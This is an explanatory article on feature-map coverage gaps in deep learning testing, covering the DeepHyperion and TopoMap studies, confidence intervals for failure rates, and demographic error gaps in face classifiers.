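# Coverage gaps in feature maps and under-represented feature values in deployed deep learning systems

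## What is a feature map of inputs, and what counts as a gap in it?

A deep learning system is software whose behaviour comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, rather than from rules written by programmers. To build one that reads handwritten digits, developers collect images and label each one with the digit it shows. They then run a training procedure on these images, the training set, which adjusts the numbers until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. They use a second set of labelled images, the validation set, to compare versions of the network, and a third, the test set, for a final check. The three sets together are the development data. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the network reads correctly, and people usually judge the whole system by this one figure.

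Test accuracy can make a network look more reliable than it is. The field's standard small example is MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In *DEEPHYPERION*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) trained a popular network on MNIST and measured a test accuracy of 99.8%. The network therefore misread two in every thousand test images, but the accuracy figure doesn't show what those images have in common. If one test image in five hundred had a thin, broken stroke, the network could misread every such image and still score 99.8%. The researchers then used DeepHyperion, a program that alters digits to find errors, and found misread images at more than a hundred distinct combinations of stroke properties.

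A feature map is a grid in which each axis represents one feature of the inputs, and each input is placed in the cell that matches its measurements. A cell is one combination of intervals, with one interval per feature. A feature is a property that a person can name and a program can measure, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the sharpness of the bends in a road. Most features describe the input itself, but some describe what the system does with it, such as how much a self-driving car turns its steering wheel along a given road. A misbehaviour is an output that differs from the expected one, such as a 5 read as a 6 or a car that leaves its lane.

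"Feature map" more commonly means a set of neurons inside an image-recognition network that share an input and together detect a pattern in it, such as a colour or a texture. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) looks for weak spots in maps of that kind. From here on, the term always means the grid of inputs, which lies outside the network. If the axes were stroke thickness and slant, for example, a given image of a digit would land in the same cell whichever network read it.

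### A map with sixteen cells

*Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a map of digits that has four intervals of boldness and four of discontinuity. Building such a map involves measuring the features of each input, dividing each feature's range into intervals, placing each input in the matching cell, and counting the inputs in each cell.

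Both measurements are simple. Boldness is the number of light pixels in the image: MNIST digits are light on a dark ground, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and any pixel above 127 counts. For discontinuity, a program traces the image into separate curves and adds up the distances between the end of one piece and the start of the next. (Human assessors picked out both features after looking through sample digits.)

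Discretising means cutting each range into intervals. On the larger maps in the same paper, boldness runs from 0 to 207 light pixels and discontinuity from 0 to 35 units of distance. Four equal intervals are then about 52 light pixels wide for boldness and 8.75 units wide for discontinuity.

To place a digit, the software computes an index along each axis:

index = ⌊ G × (f − min) / (max − min) ⌋

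Here G is the number of intervals, f the digit's value, min and max the ends of the range, and the brackets mean rounding down. Take a digit with 60 light pixels and gaps that add up to 10. Its boldness index is 4 × 60 / 207 = 1.16, rounded down to 1, and its discontinuity index is 4 × 10 / 35 = 1.14, again 1. Counting starts from zero, so the digit goes into the second interval on both axes. (A digit at the very top of a range comes out at 4, one step off the grid, and has to go back into the last interval.)

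What remains is to count. Suppose a developer places 1,600 digits and gets the following numbers, which are invented for the illustration:

| Boldness (light pixels) | Gaps 0–8.75 | Gaps 8.75–17.5 | Gaps 17.5–26.25 | Gaps 26.25–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155–207 (very bold) | 130 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 104–155 | 420 | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| 52–104 | 560 | 110 | 18 | 2 |
| 0–52 (thin) | 240 | 50 | 7 | 0 |

Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least a stated number of inputs. Zohdinasab and colleagues count a cell as filled once it holds one input. By that standard, the developer has covered 12 of 16 cells, or 75%. Coverage drops to 56% if a filled cell must hold at least ten inputs, and to 31% if it must hold at least a hundred.

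The meaning of coverage also depends on whether the map holds the training set, the test set or the output of a program that generates tests. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) used feature-map coverage to compare programs that generate test roads for lane-keeping software. High coverage there shows that a program generated a wide variety of roads, but not that the lane-keeping software was trained on such roads.

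The developer also chooses how finely to divide the grid. Four intervals per axis are enough for a demonstration. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, more than 25 per axis for a map that has to separate failing inputs from correct ones, though they used at most 25 in their own experiments. A full 25-by-25 grid has 625 cells, so the developer's 1,600 digits would average fewer than three per cell, and many cells that looked well filled on the small map would turn out to contain gaps.

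The ends of each range in the map come from inputs already seen, and DeepHyperion extends its map as new values turn up. If the first input lands at position (2, 3), the map has one cell, which is full. If the next lands at (5, 1), the map grows to four cells by three, with two filled, so one new input has cut coverage from 100% to 17%. More worryingly, a stroke bolder than any in the data does not appear as an empty cell, because the grid stops short of it.

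### Four kinds of cell

The cells of such a map fall into four kinds: well populated, underpopulated, empty but feasible, and infeasible.

The threshold below which a cell counts as underpopulated is a convention. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) calls a cell underpopulated if it holds fewer inputs than the average cell. In the invented table the average is 100, so five cells are well populated and seven of the filled cells are underpopulated. A few crowded cells raise the average, which tends to leave most of the others below it. The threshold also rises with the size of the collection. If every count were multiplied by a hundred, the same seven cells would still be underpopulated, although one of them would hold 5,000 digits. The rule worked for picking target cells in an experiment with generated inputs, but it is a crude test of whether there are enough data to train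 on or to judge the system by.

Empty cells are harder to interpret, because feasible and infeasible ones both appear as zeros. Some combinations are impossible by definition. A road that never changes direction cannot contain a sharp bend, so on a map of roads the corner for "no turns, very sharp turns" will always be empty. For digits, feasibility is less clear. The table has a zero for thin strokes with very wide gaps, though a failing pen could plausibly produce a 5 like that. It also has a zero for very bold strokes with very wide gaps, but it is doubtful that a digit that thick and that broken could be legible within 28 by 28 pixels.

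A single genuine input in an empty cell, whether from new handwriting or a search program, shows that the cell's combination of feature values is possible. A failed search is weaker evidence that the combination is impossible, because the search may have been poor. For this reason, Zohdinasab and colleagues limited their experiments on empty cells to those next to filled ones, where an input is more likely to exist. They also give checking whether a combination is feasible as one reason to target an empty cell. Many empty cells can be filled. According to Zohdinasab and colleagues, DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of the program, filled up to 200% more cells than the original training set. This result is weaker evidence if the altered images no longer match their labels.

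Only underpopulated cells and empty but feasible cells are coverage gaps. Infeasible cells need no data, but including them in the denominator makes full coverage impossible. If two of the four zeros in the table are infeasible, the developer's true coverage is 12 of 14 cells (86%), rather than 12 of 16 (75%).

### Misbehaviour probability, and why small counts mislead

So far the map records only where the inputs are. To add the system's performance, developers run it on the inputs in each cell and record the share on which it misbehaves, called the cell's misbehaviour probability. In Zohdinasab and colleagues' sixteen-cell map, the misread digits lie along the row of thinnest strokes and among bold strokes with moderate gaps. The earlier DeepHyperion study, whose digits were all 5s, attributed the errors on bold digits to thick strokes that close part of the 5 into a circle, making it look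 like a 6 or a 9.

A failure rate computed from few inputs can be badly wrong. If a cell holds five inputs and the system fails on all of them, the observed failure rate is 100%, but a true rate of 60% would produce five failures about one time in thirteen. On a map with hundreds of cells, some are bound to show misleading rates like this by chance. Five correct answers by chance are more dangerous, because they make an unreliable cell look safe.

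A confidence interval puts a range around the observed share. At the 95% level, the method that computes the range captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The textbook version fails when all inputs go the same way: it shrinks to zero width and so claims certainty from five examples. DeepHyperion therefore uses the interval that the statistician E. B. Wilson proposed in 1927, which behaves well with small samples. For n inputs, an observed share p and a constant z that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), its lower bound is

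[ p + z²/2n − z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

When every input fails, p is 1, most of the terms cancel, and the bound shrinks to n / (n + z²).

Zohdinasab and colleagues call a combination of features highly failure-prone if its misbehaviour probability exceeds 0.8 and the lower bound of the Wilson interval exceeds 0.65. At 95% confidence, five failures in five inputs give a lower bound of 5 / (5 + 3.84), about 0.57, so the combination does not qualify. Seven failures in seven inputs fall just short, and eight in eight qualify with a lower bound of about 0.68. A combination needs more inputs if some of them do not fail. For example, 17 failures in 20 inputs fall short at 0.64, while 18 in 20 qualify at 0.70. With 39 or more inputs, the second condition is redundant because any misbehaviour probability above 0.8 then has a lower bound above 0.65.

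These calculations assume a 95% confidence level, but the DeepHyperion paper does not give one, and neither does the doctoral thesis that restates the rule, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024). The omission matters because software packages have different defaults. The *binom_conf_interval* function in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, computes a Wilson interval at about 68% by default. At that level, two failures in two inputs give a lower bound of 0.67, which is enough to mark the cell as failure-prone. At 99%, it would take thirteen failures in thirteen inputs. Anyone who wants to reproduce the thick borders on the published maps has to find out which level the researchers used.

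The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate in cells that look safe. With no failures in five inputs, the bound is about 0.43 at 95% confidence, so the system might still fail on two inputs in five. With no failures in a hundred inputs, the bound is below 0.04. A developer can therefore define "too few to judge the system by" more precisely than as a below-average count, by deciding what failure rate is tolerable and calculating how many inputs are needed to rule out a higher one.

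The DeepHyperion probabilities are calculated from inputs that a search program made while looking for failures, and each new digit is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. Even in a well-filled cell, a value of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the network would misread nine in ten of the digits people write in that style. Wilson's formula also assumes independent trials, and near-copies are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. The published maps show the mean of the shares from separate runs, so a run that put one input in the cell weighs as much as a run that put fifty there. For example, one failure in one input and ten failures in fifty average to 0.6, although only 11 of the 51 inputs failed.

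Zohdinasab and colleagues use these numbers to shade the cells of the map. Dark cells meet both conditions of the DeepHyperion rule, grey cells hold inputs and have a misbehaviour probability of 0.8 or less, and white cells are empty. The cell with five failures in five fits none of these categories, because its estimate is too uncertain for dark and its failure rate is too high for grey. An underpopulated cell may be dark or grey, so these two shades don't show how well populated a cell is. A crowded cell may also contain inputs on which the system fails, even if the system handles every training example in that cell correctly.

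### Gaps before release and after it

Feature maps expose two problems at different times. Before release, a gap is a region where nobody has properly tested the system. The developers can see it on the map of their own data and decide whether to fill it, warn users away from it, or accept the risk.

After release, the system receives operational data, the inputs from real use, and these may favour feature values that were rare in development. Suppose the digit reader is used on forms filled in with hard pencils. In the invented table, thin strokes with wide gaps (17.5 to 26.25 units) account for 7 of 1,600 digits, or 0.4%. On the pencilled forms they might make up 10%. If the network reads half of these digits correctly and 99.8% of all others, its overall accuracy falls from 99.6% in development to 94.8% on the forms, even though the network hasn't changed. Zohdinasab and colleagues call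 this kind of change a development-to-operation ("dev2op") shift. The thin, broken stroke is then an under-represented feature value, meaning that it is much rarer in the development data than its frequency in use warrants.

A map drawn before release can show that the cell holds only seven digits, but not that a tenth of the forms will fall in it. Showing that requires data from operation, which researchers often lack. Zohdinasab and colleagues had no such data, so they chose the cells for their experiments from a map of generated inputs.

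## How are the features on the axes chosen?

Whether a map has a coverage gap depends on the choice of axes and intervals as well as on the data. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, placed images from the MNIST test set on six maps, each a 25-by-25 grid of 625 cells. The images filled 88 cells (14%) when the axes were rotation and discontinuity, and 217 (35%) when they were rotation and boldness. The map with the most filled cells, 278 (44%), had axes that came from inside a neural network.

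Developers can ask people to look at examples and name what varies between them, or have a program derive the axes from a network. They can also do without axes and let a program sort the inputs into groups.

### Features that people name

Zohdinasab and colleagues began choosing the features for DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS with open coding, in which people tag examples with their own labels instead of working from a fixed list. In a pilot study for digits, three assessors each tagged 20 of 30 MNIST images, so each image had two assessors. A tag combined a feature name with a rating from −2 to +2, and a web application listed the existing tags so that the assessors would use the same names.

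The pilot produced the features boldness, discontinuity and smoothness (the absence of sharp angles). When the assessors met afterwards to settle the definitions, they added rotation, the tilt of the digit from the vertical. Each assessor then rated another 200 images alone, 600 in all.

The researchers next wrote a program to measure each feature, and kept a measurement only if it correlated significantly with the human ratings. They did the same for the shapes of virtual roads, with four assessors, 40 roads in the pilot and 400 afterwards. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the measurement tracks the ratings perfectly, and 0 means it does not track them at all.

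| Feature | What the program measures | Agreement between assessors | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: discontinuity | Total distance between separate pieces of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit: boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit: rotation | Angle between the digit's main direction and the vertical | 100% (at the meeting) | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the traced curves | 66% | 0.05 |
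| Road: orientation | Number of compass sectors the road covers | 89.5% | 0.66 |
| Road: complexity | Number of changes of direction above 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road: smoothness | Sharpness of the tightest bend | 95.8% | −0.60 |

(The last correlation is negative because a smoother road has gentler bends.)

Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the smoothness of digits as a feature because the assessors only partly agreed on it and the measurement failed to track their ratings. The researchers counted two ratings as agreeing if they differed by at most one point. Two people choosing at random among five ratings would meet this lenient standard 52% of the time, so the assessors' 66% agreement is not far above chance. Without a measure of smoothness, the researchers' maps cannot show whether angular digits are rare in the data, and they had no evidence that sharp angles are harmless.

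The test for keeping a measurement was also lenient. With 600 ratings, a correlation of about 0.08 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Rotation's correlation of 0.43 is well above that, but if the relationship is linear, the measurement accounts for just 18% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 81% for discontinuity. Two digits that look equally tilted to a person may therefore be placed several cells apart. A gap on the rotation axis is harder to interpret than one on the discontinuity axis because it may partly reflect measurement error.

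Even when everyone agrees on a feature, the formula used to measure it can change which gaps appear. DeepHyperion originally measured the smoothness of a road by the radius of its tightest bend. DeepHyperion-CS uses curvature, which is one divided by the radius. Suppose radii from 0 to 500 metres are split into 25 intervals of 20 metres. Bends of 10 and 15 metres then share an interval, while bends of 200 and 400 metres are ten intervals apart. If the 25 intervals instead cover curvatures from 0 to 0.1 per metre, the two sharp bends are eight intervals apart and the two gentle ones are in neighbouring intervals. Zohdinasab and colleagues made the change because the radius spread smooth roads over a wide range of values, although such roads rarely cause trouble.

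Two more road features, the variation in steering angle and the car's average position in the lane, describe how the car drives. The researchers took both from a study of driving quality by Jahangirova and colleagues, without collecting ratings for them. Gaps on these axes are harder to fill because a developer can draw a road with six turns, but has to run the car to find out whether a road makes it drive near the edge of its lane.

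Tagging took up to a minute per image, so the 600 digits needed at most ten hours. Finding suitable people is often the harder part. Zohdinasab points out that defining and measuring features takes several domain experts.

The sample also limits what the assessors can notice. A property that occurs in 1% of images has a 26% chance of appearing among the 30 pilot images. The features they overlook for this reason are likely to be ones whose unusual values are rare in the data, which are the values a search for coverage gaps should find.

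### Axes from inside a network

Zohdinasab and colleagues found no workable set of hand-defined, measurable features for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. So their program DeepTheia, which also generates new test images, takes its axes from a neural network.

A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Near the last layer, the image has become a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Similar images tend to have similar lists. DeepTheia can take this list from the network under test or from VGG16, a general-purpose image-recognition network developed at the University of Oxford.

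The list is far too long for each number to have its own axis, so DeepTheia shortens it with principal component analysis. This method treats each list as a point in a many-dimensional space and finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. An image's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the map. The map is still a grid of inputs, but an image's cell now depends on which network produced the numbers.

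To judge the axes, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the impurity of each filled cell:

impurity = 1 − (p² + q²)

Here p is the cell's misbehaviour probability, and q is the share of its inputs that the system handles correctly. Impurity is 0 if the system fails on every input or on none, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if it fails on half. With one failure in ten inputs, impurity is 1 − (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.18. A low average impurity over the filled cells means the axes group inputs on which the system behaves alike.

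The researchers trained two networks to recognize digits, a strong one with a test accuracy of 99.11% and a weak one with 88.12%. When the axes came from the strong network, the MNIST test images filled 225 cells with an average impurity of 0.004. When the axes came from the weak network, the images filled 278 cells, but the average impurity was 0.196. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that the weak network had not learned which digits belong together, so it scattered similar ones over many cells. Scatter inflates coverage, so a map with more filled cells can be worse. A program that dropped 1,000 images into 625 cells at random would fill about 500 of them, but the cells would be meaningless.

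The gap between 0.004 and 0.196 nevertheless exaggerates the difference between the axes, because the two maps record the errors of different classifiers. The strong network misclassifies 89 of the 10,000 test images. Even if each error made a separate cell as impure as possible, the average over 278 cells would be 0.16, so the 0.196 must reflect the weak network's errors. Any network that misclassifies 12% of its inputs will tend to produce mixed cells. If errors fell at random in large cells, the impurity would be about 0.21 for the weak network and 0.02 for the strong one. A fairer test would change only the axes.

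Among the remaining maps, impurity barely differed on the test images, at 0.008 for VGG16 and 0.005 to 0.007 for the three pairs of hand-picked features. It differed more on generated inputs, which contain many more failures and where the strong network's axes had an impurity of 0.028, rotation with boldness 0.031, VGG16 0.052, and the other two hand-picked pairs 0.070 and 0.083. So for digits, automatic axes can separate failures about as well as the best hand-picked pair.

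Impurity is also a flawed measure for sparse maps because a cell with one input always scores 0. On the photograph maps, about 40% of the filled cells held a single image. The average impurity for photographs of pizza, with axes from VGG16, was 0.039, but leaving out single-image cells would raise it to about 0.065. Finer intervals tend to lower impurity because they produce more single-input cells, and it reaches 0 when every input has its own cell. Developers therefore can't choose the number of intervals by minimising impurity alone.

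### Can people recognise what a cell contains?

An axis from a network has no name such as "boldness", so Zohdinasab and colleagues tested whether people could at least see that images in the same cell belong together. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 40 surveys for digits and 40 for photographs. Each survey showed ten pairs of image groups. In each pair, one group held four images from a single cell, and the other held four from different cells. The workers chose the group with the more similar images or said there was no difference.

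On both datasets, the workers judged the images from one cell to be more alike in 78.25% of their answers. They chose the mixed group in 4% of answers for digits and 8.75% for photographs. The result shows that the cells are not arbitrary, but the comparison was easy because the mixed images came from cells at least nine steps apart. The study therefore doesn't show that people can distinguish neighbouring cells. The workers also didn't have to name what the images had in common.

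The study also left out the sparsest cells, since it included only cells with at least four images. An empty cell is even harder to interpret. If the gap is at "thin strokes with wide gaps", a developer can ask people to write such digits, but if it lies between two unnamed coordinates, the developer can only look at images from nearby cells and guess what would lie between them.

Even explanations in familiar terms don't always help. Zohdinasab's thesis compares feature maps with methods that highlight the parts of an input that led to a network's answer. The software engineering experts who assessed these explanations found none of them useful in 28% of cases.

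### Regions instead of a grid

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) replaced the grid with regions of irregular shape. Its program, TopoMap, reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers, then groups similar inputs by clustering. It needs no access to the system under test. For MNIST, it reduced the 784 pixels of each image to 86 numbers, which preserve much more detail than a map with two axes can, and sorted the images into 90 clusters.

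TopoMap tries several ways to shorten and cluster inputs and scores the results. It trains a separate network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, and finds the pair of clusters that this network confuses most. It then picks the method for which this worst pair is easiest to tell apart. For each method that needs a fixed number of clusters, TopoMap starts with the number of classes (ten for digits) and adds ten clusters at a time until the clusters stop getting noticeably better at predicting the correct labels.

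De Vita and colleagues tried TopoMap on six datasets, including speech, news articles and images from a driving simulator. The scoring network separated the worst pair of clusters with 94% accuracy for digits but only 44% for speech, which is no better than guessing. A high score does not prove that the clusters are meaningful, because a network can also learn an arbitrary boundary through a uniform set of images.

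Human judgements gave the digit map some support. De Vita and colleagues showed workers examples from two clusters and asked them to sort new images between the two. For digits, the workers' accuracy on each pair of clusters correlated at 0.735 with that of the scoring network. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.351 and not statistically significant. One reason may be that the clusters of horse photographs differ mainly in whether the background is dark, white or open air. Such a map would be little help to a developer looking for rare poses or breeds.

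The researchers also tested whether the clusters help expose faults. They planted faults in copies of the systems, for example by removing training data or changing the learning rate, and ranked the clusters by how many of their inputs revealed each fault. They then added clusters to a test set, starting with the most revealing, until the faulty version's performance differed measurably from the original's. On average, this took 9% of the test data. Random selections of the same size exposed the faults 65% of the time.

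TopoMap's corresponding figure is 100%, but only because the researchers kept adding clusters until they exposed the fault. They also ranked the clusters using labels and the faulty system's answers, and a developer who is still deciding which inputs to label has neither. The experiment therefore shows that fault-revealing inputs are concentrated in a few regions, but not that a developer could pick those regions in advance. More encouragingly, the same regions recur across faults. One digit cluster was selected for 68% of the planted faults, although the most frequently selected CIFAR-10 cluster reached only 27%.

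DeepGini, an existing method, selects inputs for which a classifier spreads its output probabilities over several classes. It needs those probabilities but no labels. For digits, 45% of the inputs it selected helped reveal the planted faults, compared with 25% of those in TopoMap's clusters. TopoMap is more useful where developers have no access to the probabilities, or where they want to know what kind of input causes failures.

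De Vita and colleagues also compared their digit map with DeepHyperion's, using roughly the same number of regions for each digit. The similarity was 0.605, which they consider low, on a scale where 1 means that each region of one map fits inside a region of the other. They then measured how well each map separated the digits misread by each of six networks. TopoMap did better for three networks and DeepHyperion for the other three. Two maps can therefore be about equally good at isolating errors but group the digits differently, and so differ in which kinds they show as rare.

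TopoMap's clustering forms regions only where there are inputs, so a new map has small regions but, unlike a grid, no empty ones to show where the gaps are. De Vita and colleagues suggest placing later inputs on the finished map, which could reveal regions that a new dataset fails to cover. But K-means, the method used for the digit map, assigns every input to the nearest cluster. A digit unlike any in the original data would be counted in an existing region, and the developer would not see that a region was missing.

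### How quickly the cells multiply

A map with 25 intervals per axis has 625 cells with two features, 15,625 with three and 390,625 with four. If MNIST's 70,000 images were spread evenly, each cell would hold 112 images on a map with two features and about 4.5 on a map with three. With four features, at least 82% of the cells would be empty even if no two images shared a cell. Most of these cells would be empty because the grid is so large rather than because of a particular weakness in the data.

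Coarser intervals reduce the number of cells. Five intervals per axis bring a map with four features back to 625 cells, but each boldness interval then covers about 41 light pixels instead of 8, so digits that the network treats quite differently may end up in the same cell.

DeepHyperion-CS can handle more than two features, but Zohdinasab and colleagues drew only maps of pairs, which are easier to read. Three features of digits give three such maps with 1,875 cells in total, far fewer than the 15,625 in a single map with three axes. However, maps of pairs can fail to show that a combination of three properties is missing. Suppose a dataset contains thin, broken, upright digits; thin, unbroken, slanted digits; and bold, broken, slanted digits. Each pair of the properties thin, broken and slanted then occurs somewhere, although no digit has all three. The five road features would give ten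 pairs, but the researchers tested only three because driving simulations take so long.

### What a missing axis hides

When a property has no axis, a cell can look safe even though the network often fails on some of the inputs in it. Suppose a cell for thin strokes holds 90 upright digits, which the network reads correctly, and 10 slanted ones, of which it misreads 8. The developer sees a well-filled cell with a misbehaviour probability of 8%. Adding an axis for slant would separate the upright digits, which have no errors, from the slanted ones, which have a failure rate of 80%.

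Zohdinasab and colleagues observed this kind of effect on their road maps. With the same amount of variation in steering, the car sometimes left its lane and sometimes did not, depending on its average position in the lane. A map of steering alone would have mixed the two outcomes. (Position is an unsurprising predictor here, since a car that drives close to the edge has less far to go to cross it.)

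High impurity can indicate that an axis is missing, but only if the data contain some of the failing inputs. If the thin strokes in the example had all been upright, the cell would have had an impurity of 0, and developers would have had no sign that slant mattered. The road experiments had this kind of gap by design, since they simulated only flat, two-lane roads on a clear day. Even a map of those roads with every cell filled would not show how the car drives in fog.

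## Do models fail more often where their data are sparse?

A network may make errors on a certain kind of input because its training data contain few examples of it. If the test data also contain few, developers can't tell how often the network makes those errors. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a developer collects 5,000 images of thin, broken digits and puts all but three in the training set. The network may classify such digits very well, but three test images are too few to confirm this. If all 5,000 go into the test set instead, the developer can measure the error rate on such digits precisely, but it may be very high.

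Widely used face datasets contain too few dark-skinned people to test a system reliably on them. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a neural network to sort the faces in such datasets by the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale. By the network's estimates, none of the datasets had a significant share of the five darkest shades, not even those built to check fairness. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, were dark-skinned women. A system that made no mistakes on these 22 could still have a true error rate of nearly 15% for dark-skinned women (Wilson interval, 95% confidence). If a system failed on a third of them, its overall accuracy would drop by only 1.5 percentage points.

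### Why a network learns rare values badly

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. If the training examples are grouped by cell, the average is

L = Σ (n_c / N) × L_c

Here n_c is the number of examples in cell c, N is the total number of examples, and L_c is the average loss within the cell. Each cell's loss is therefore weighted by the cell's share of the data. In the invented table of 1,600 digits, a reduction in average loss in the cell with 560 digits counts 80 times as much as an equal reduction in the cell with seven.

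The weighting is only part of the explanation, because a large network can often bring the loss close to zero on every training example, including the rare ones. It may then have memorised the seven digits without learning what thin, broken digits have in common. It has to extrapolate to a new digit of this kind from digits that look rather different, and the training data do little to constrain its output. If the cell is empty, the training loss doesn't depend on the network's output there.

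A network may also rely on a cue that holds only for common cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that calls any dog in the snow a wolf. If most training photographs show wolves on snow and dogs on grass, the network can reach a low average loss by using the ground as its cue. Dogs and snow are each common in such data, but dogs on snow are rare, and the network fails on them.

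Models can handle some rare combinations well. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) discusses vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text. People seldom write "yellow banana" because the colour is obvious, yet the models handle such pairs well. Both words are common, and yellow looks much the same on any object. Other concepts combine less regularly. For example, a scene "before a game" looks very different from one "before an exam". An empty cell on a feature map may therefore be harmless if the network has learned each feature separately and the features combine in a regular way, but confirming this requires testing inputs from that cell.

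### What the misbehaviour maps show

DeepHyperion's maps show that failures cluster at particular combinations of features. On the map of rotation and boldness, the model was very likely to fail on thin, left-leaning digits. For the driving system, Zohdinasab and colleagues found a clear region of high misbehaviour probability where a road had at least one very sharp turn and the car drove close to the edge of its lane. The map of lane position and steering had another such region.

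They found no such region on the map of the number of turns and the tightest bend, both of which describe only the road. The later DeepHyperion-CS study concludes from a sixteen-cell map that the car has trouble with sharp bends however many turns the road has. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two maps apply different standards. The later map circles cells whose input made the car leave its lane, whereas the earlier one highlights only cells where more than 80% of the inputs did so.

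These maps are weaker evidence that failures cluster where training data are sparse, because they don't show how many training examples each cell contained. The driving network learned from an autopilot's trips along 30 randomly generated roads at up to 15 miles per hour. Sharp bends may have been rare on those roads, but they are also harder to drive, regardless of how many the network was trained on.

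The failure rates also come from inputs generated by a search for failures, so they don't represent the rates on natural inputs. For the digit maps, DeepHyperion started with 900 test images of the digit 5. It repeatedly picked a filled cell, altered the digit there slightly, and kept the result if it fell in an empty cell or came closer to being misread than the digit already in its cell. Most new digits were therefore variants of the hardest ones found so far. In an hour, the search on the map of rotation and boldness produced about 7,300 misread digits on average, whereas the network misreads only about 20 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The search on the road maps likewise favored roads that brought the car close to the edge of its lane, which makes the link between lane position and failure even less surprising.

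### Error rates on faces

For natural inputs, the best-known evidence is *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lighter types as light and the three darker ones as dark. In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The error rates were:

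| Program | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned women | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Dark-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but at least 61% of each program's errors. Photograph quality was a possible explanation, since the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had similar resolution and consistent lighting. The error rates for dark-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, compared with at most 1.6% for light-skinned men. No program made a mistake on the light-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them, so the true error rate could still be 12%.

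The study found a large difference in error rates, but it can't establish that sparse training data caused the difference, because the companies did not describe their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may not be the only cause. It may be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were less common in the training data.

The results for men also complicate the explanation. Face++ did slightly better on dark-skinned men than on light-skinned men. In Adience, a public benchmark for gender classification, dark-skinned men were even rarer (6.4%) than dark-skinned women (7.4%). If the commercial training sets had a similar make-up and rarity alone caused the errors, dark-skinned men would have had the highest error rate.

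According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies later updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for dark-skinned women. The faces were therefore not too hard to classify. But an update can change the network or the decision threshold as well as the data, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the gaps.

Audits from 2025 and 2026 find that large gaps persist in some systems but not in others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. On faces from version 2.1, InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% of Black women and DeepFace 32.5%. On faces from version 3.5, both correctly classified 58.5%. The third classifier, FairFace, correctly classified at least 95.5% of women in every racial group.

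FairFace's training photographs were balanced by race, so the comparison is consistent with training data affecting accuracy. It isn't a controlled test, because the classifiers also differ in other ways. Generated faces have no true gender beyond the one requested from the generator, but FairFace's results suggest that the images showed it clearly enough. Expression also mattered. On faces from version 2.1, InsightFace classified 84.8% of "happy" women correctly but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. A map with axes for only race and gender would average over that difference.

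The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) concerns a facial recognition algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that its false positive rate, the share of searches that return a match for someone who isn't in the database, was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. When the person was in the database, the algorithm found them in more than 99% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

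The Home Office plans to use a different algorithm, from Idemia, in a new national service. Biometric Update reports that the algorithm produced no false positives for any group over a range of thresholds. If the two tests used comparable photographs, the faces themselves don't make a gap of more than a hundredfold between groups unavoidable. The figures don't show whether the better system had more varied training data, a better network or a better threshold.

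Higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested how well eight models that process text and images could tell whether two photographs show the same person. The model with the best overall accuracy on one benchmark also had the largest gap between ethnic groups.

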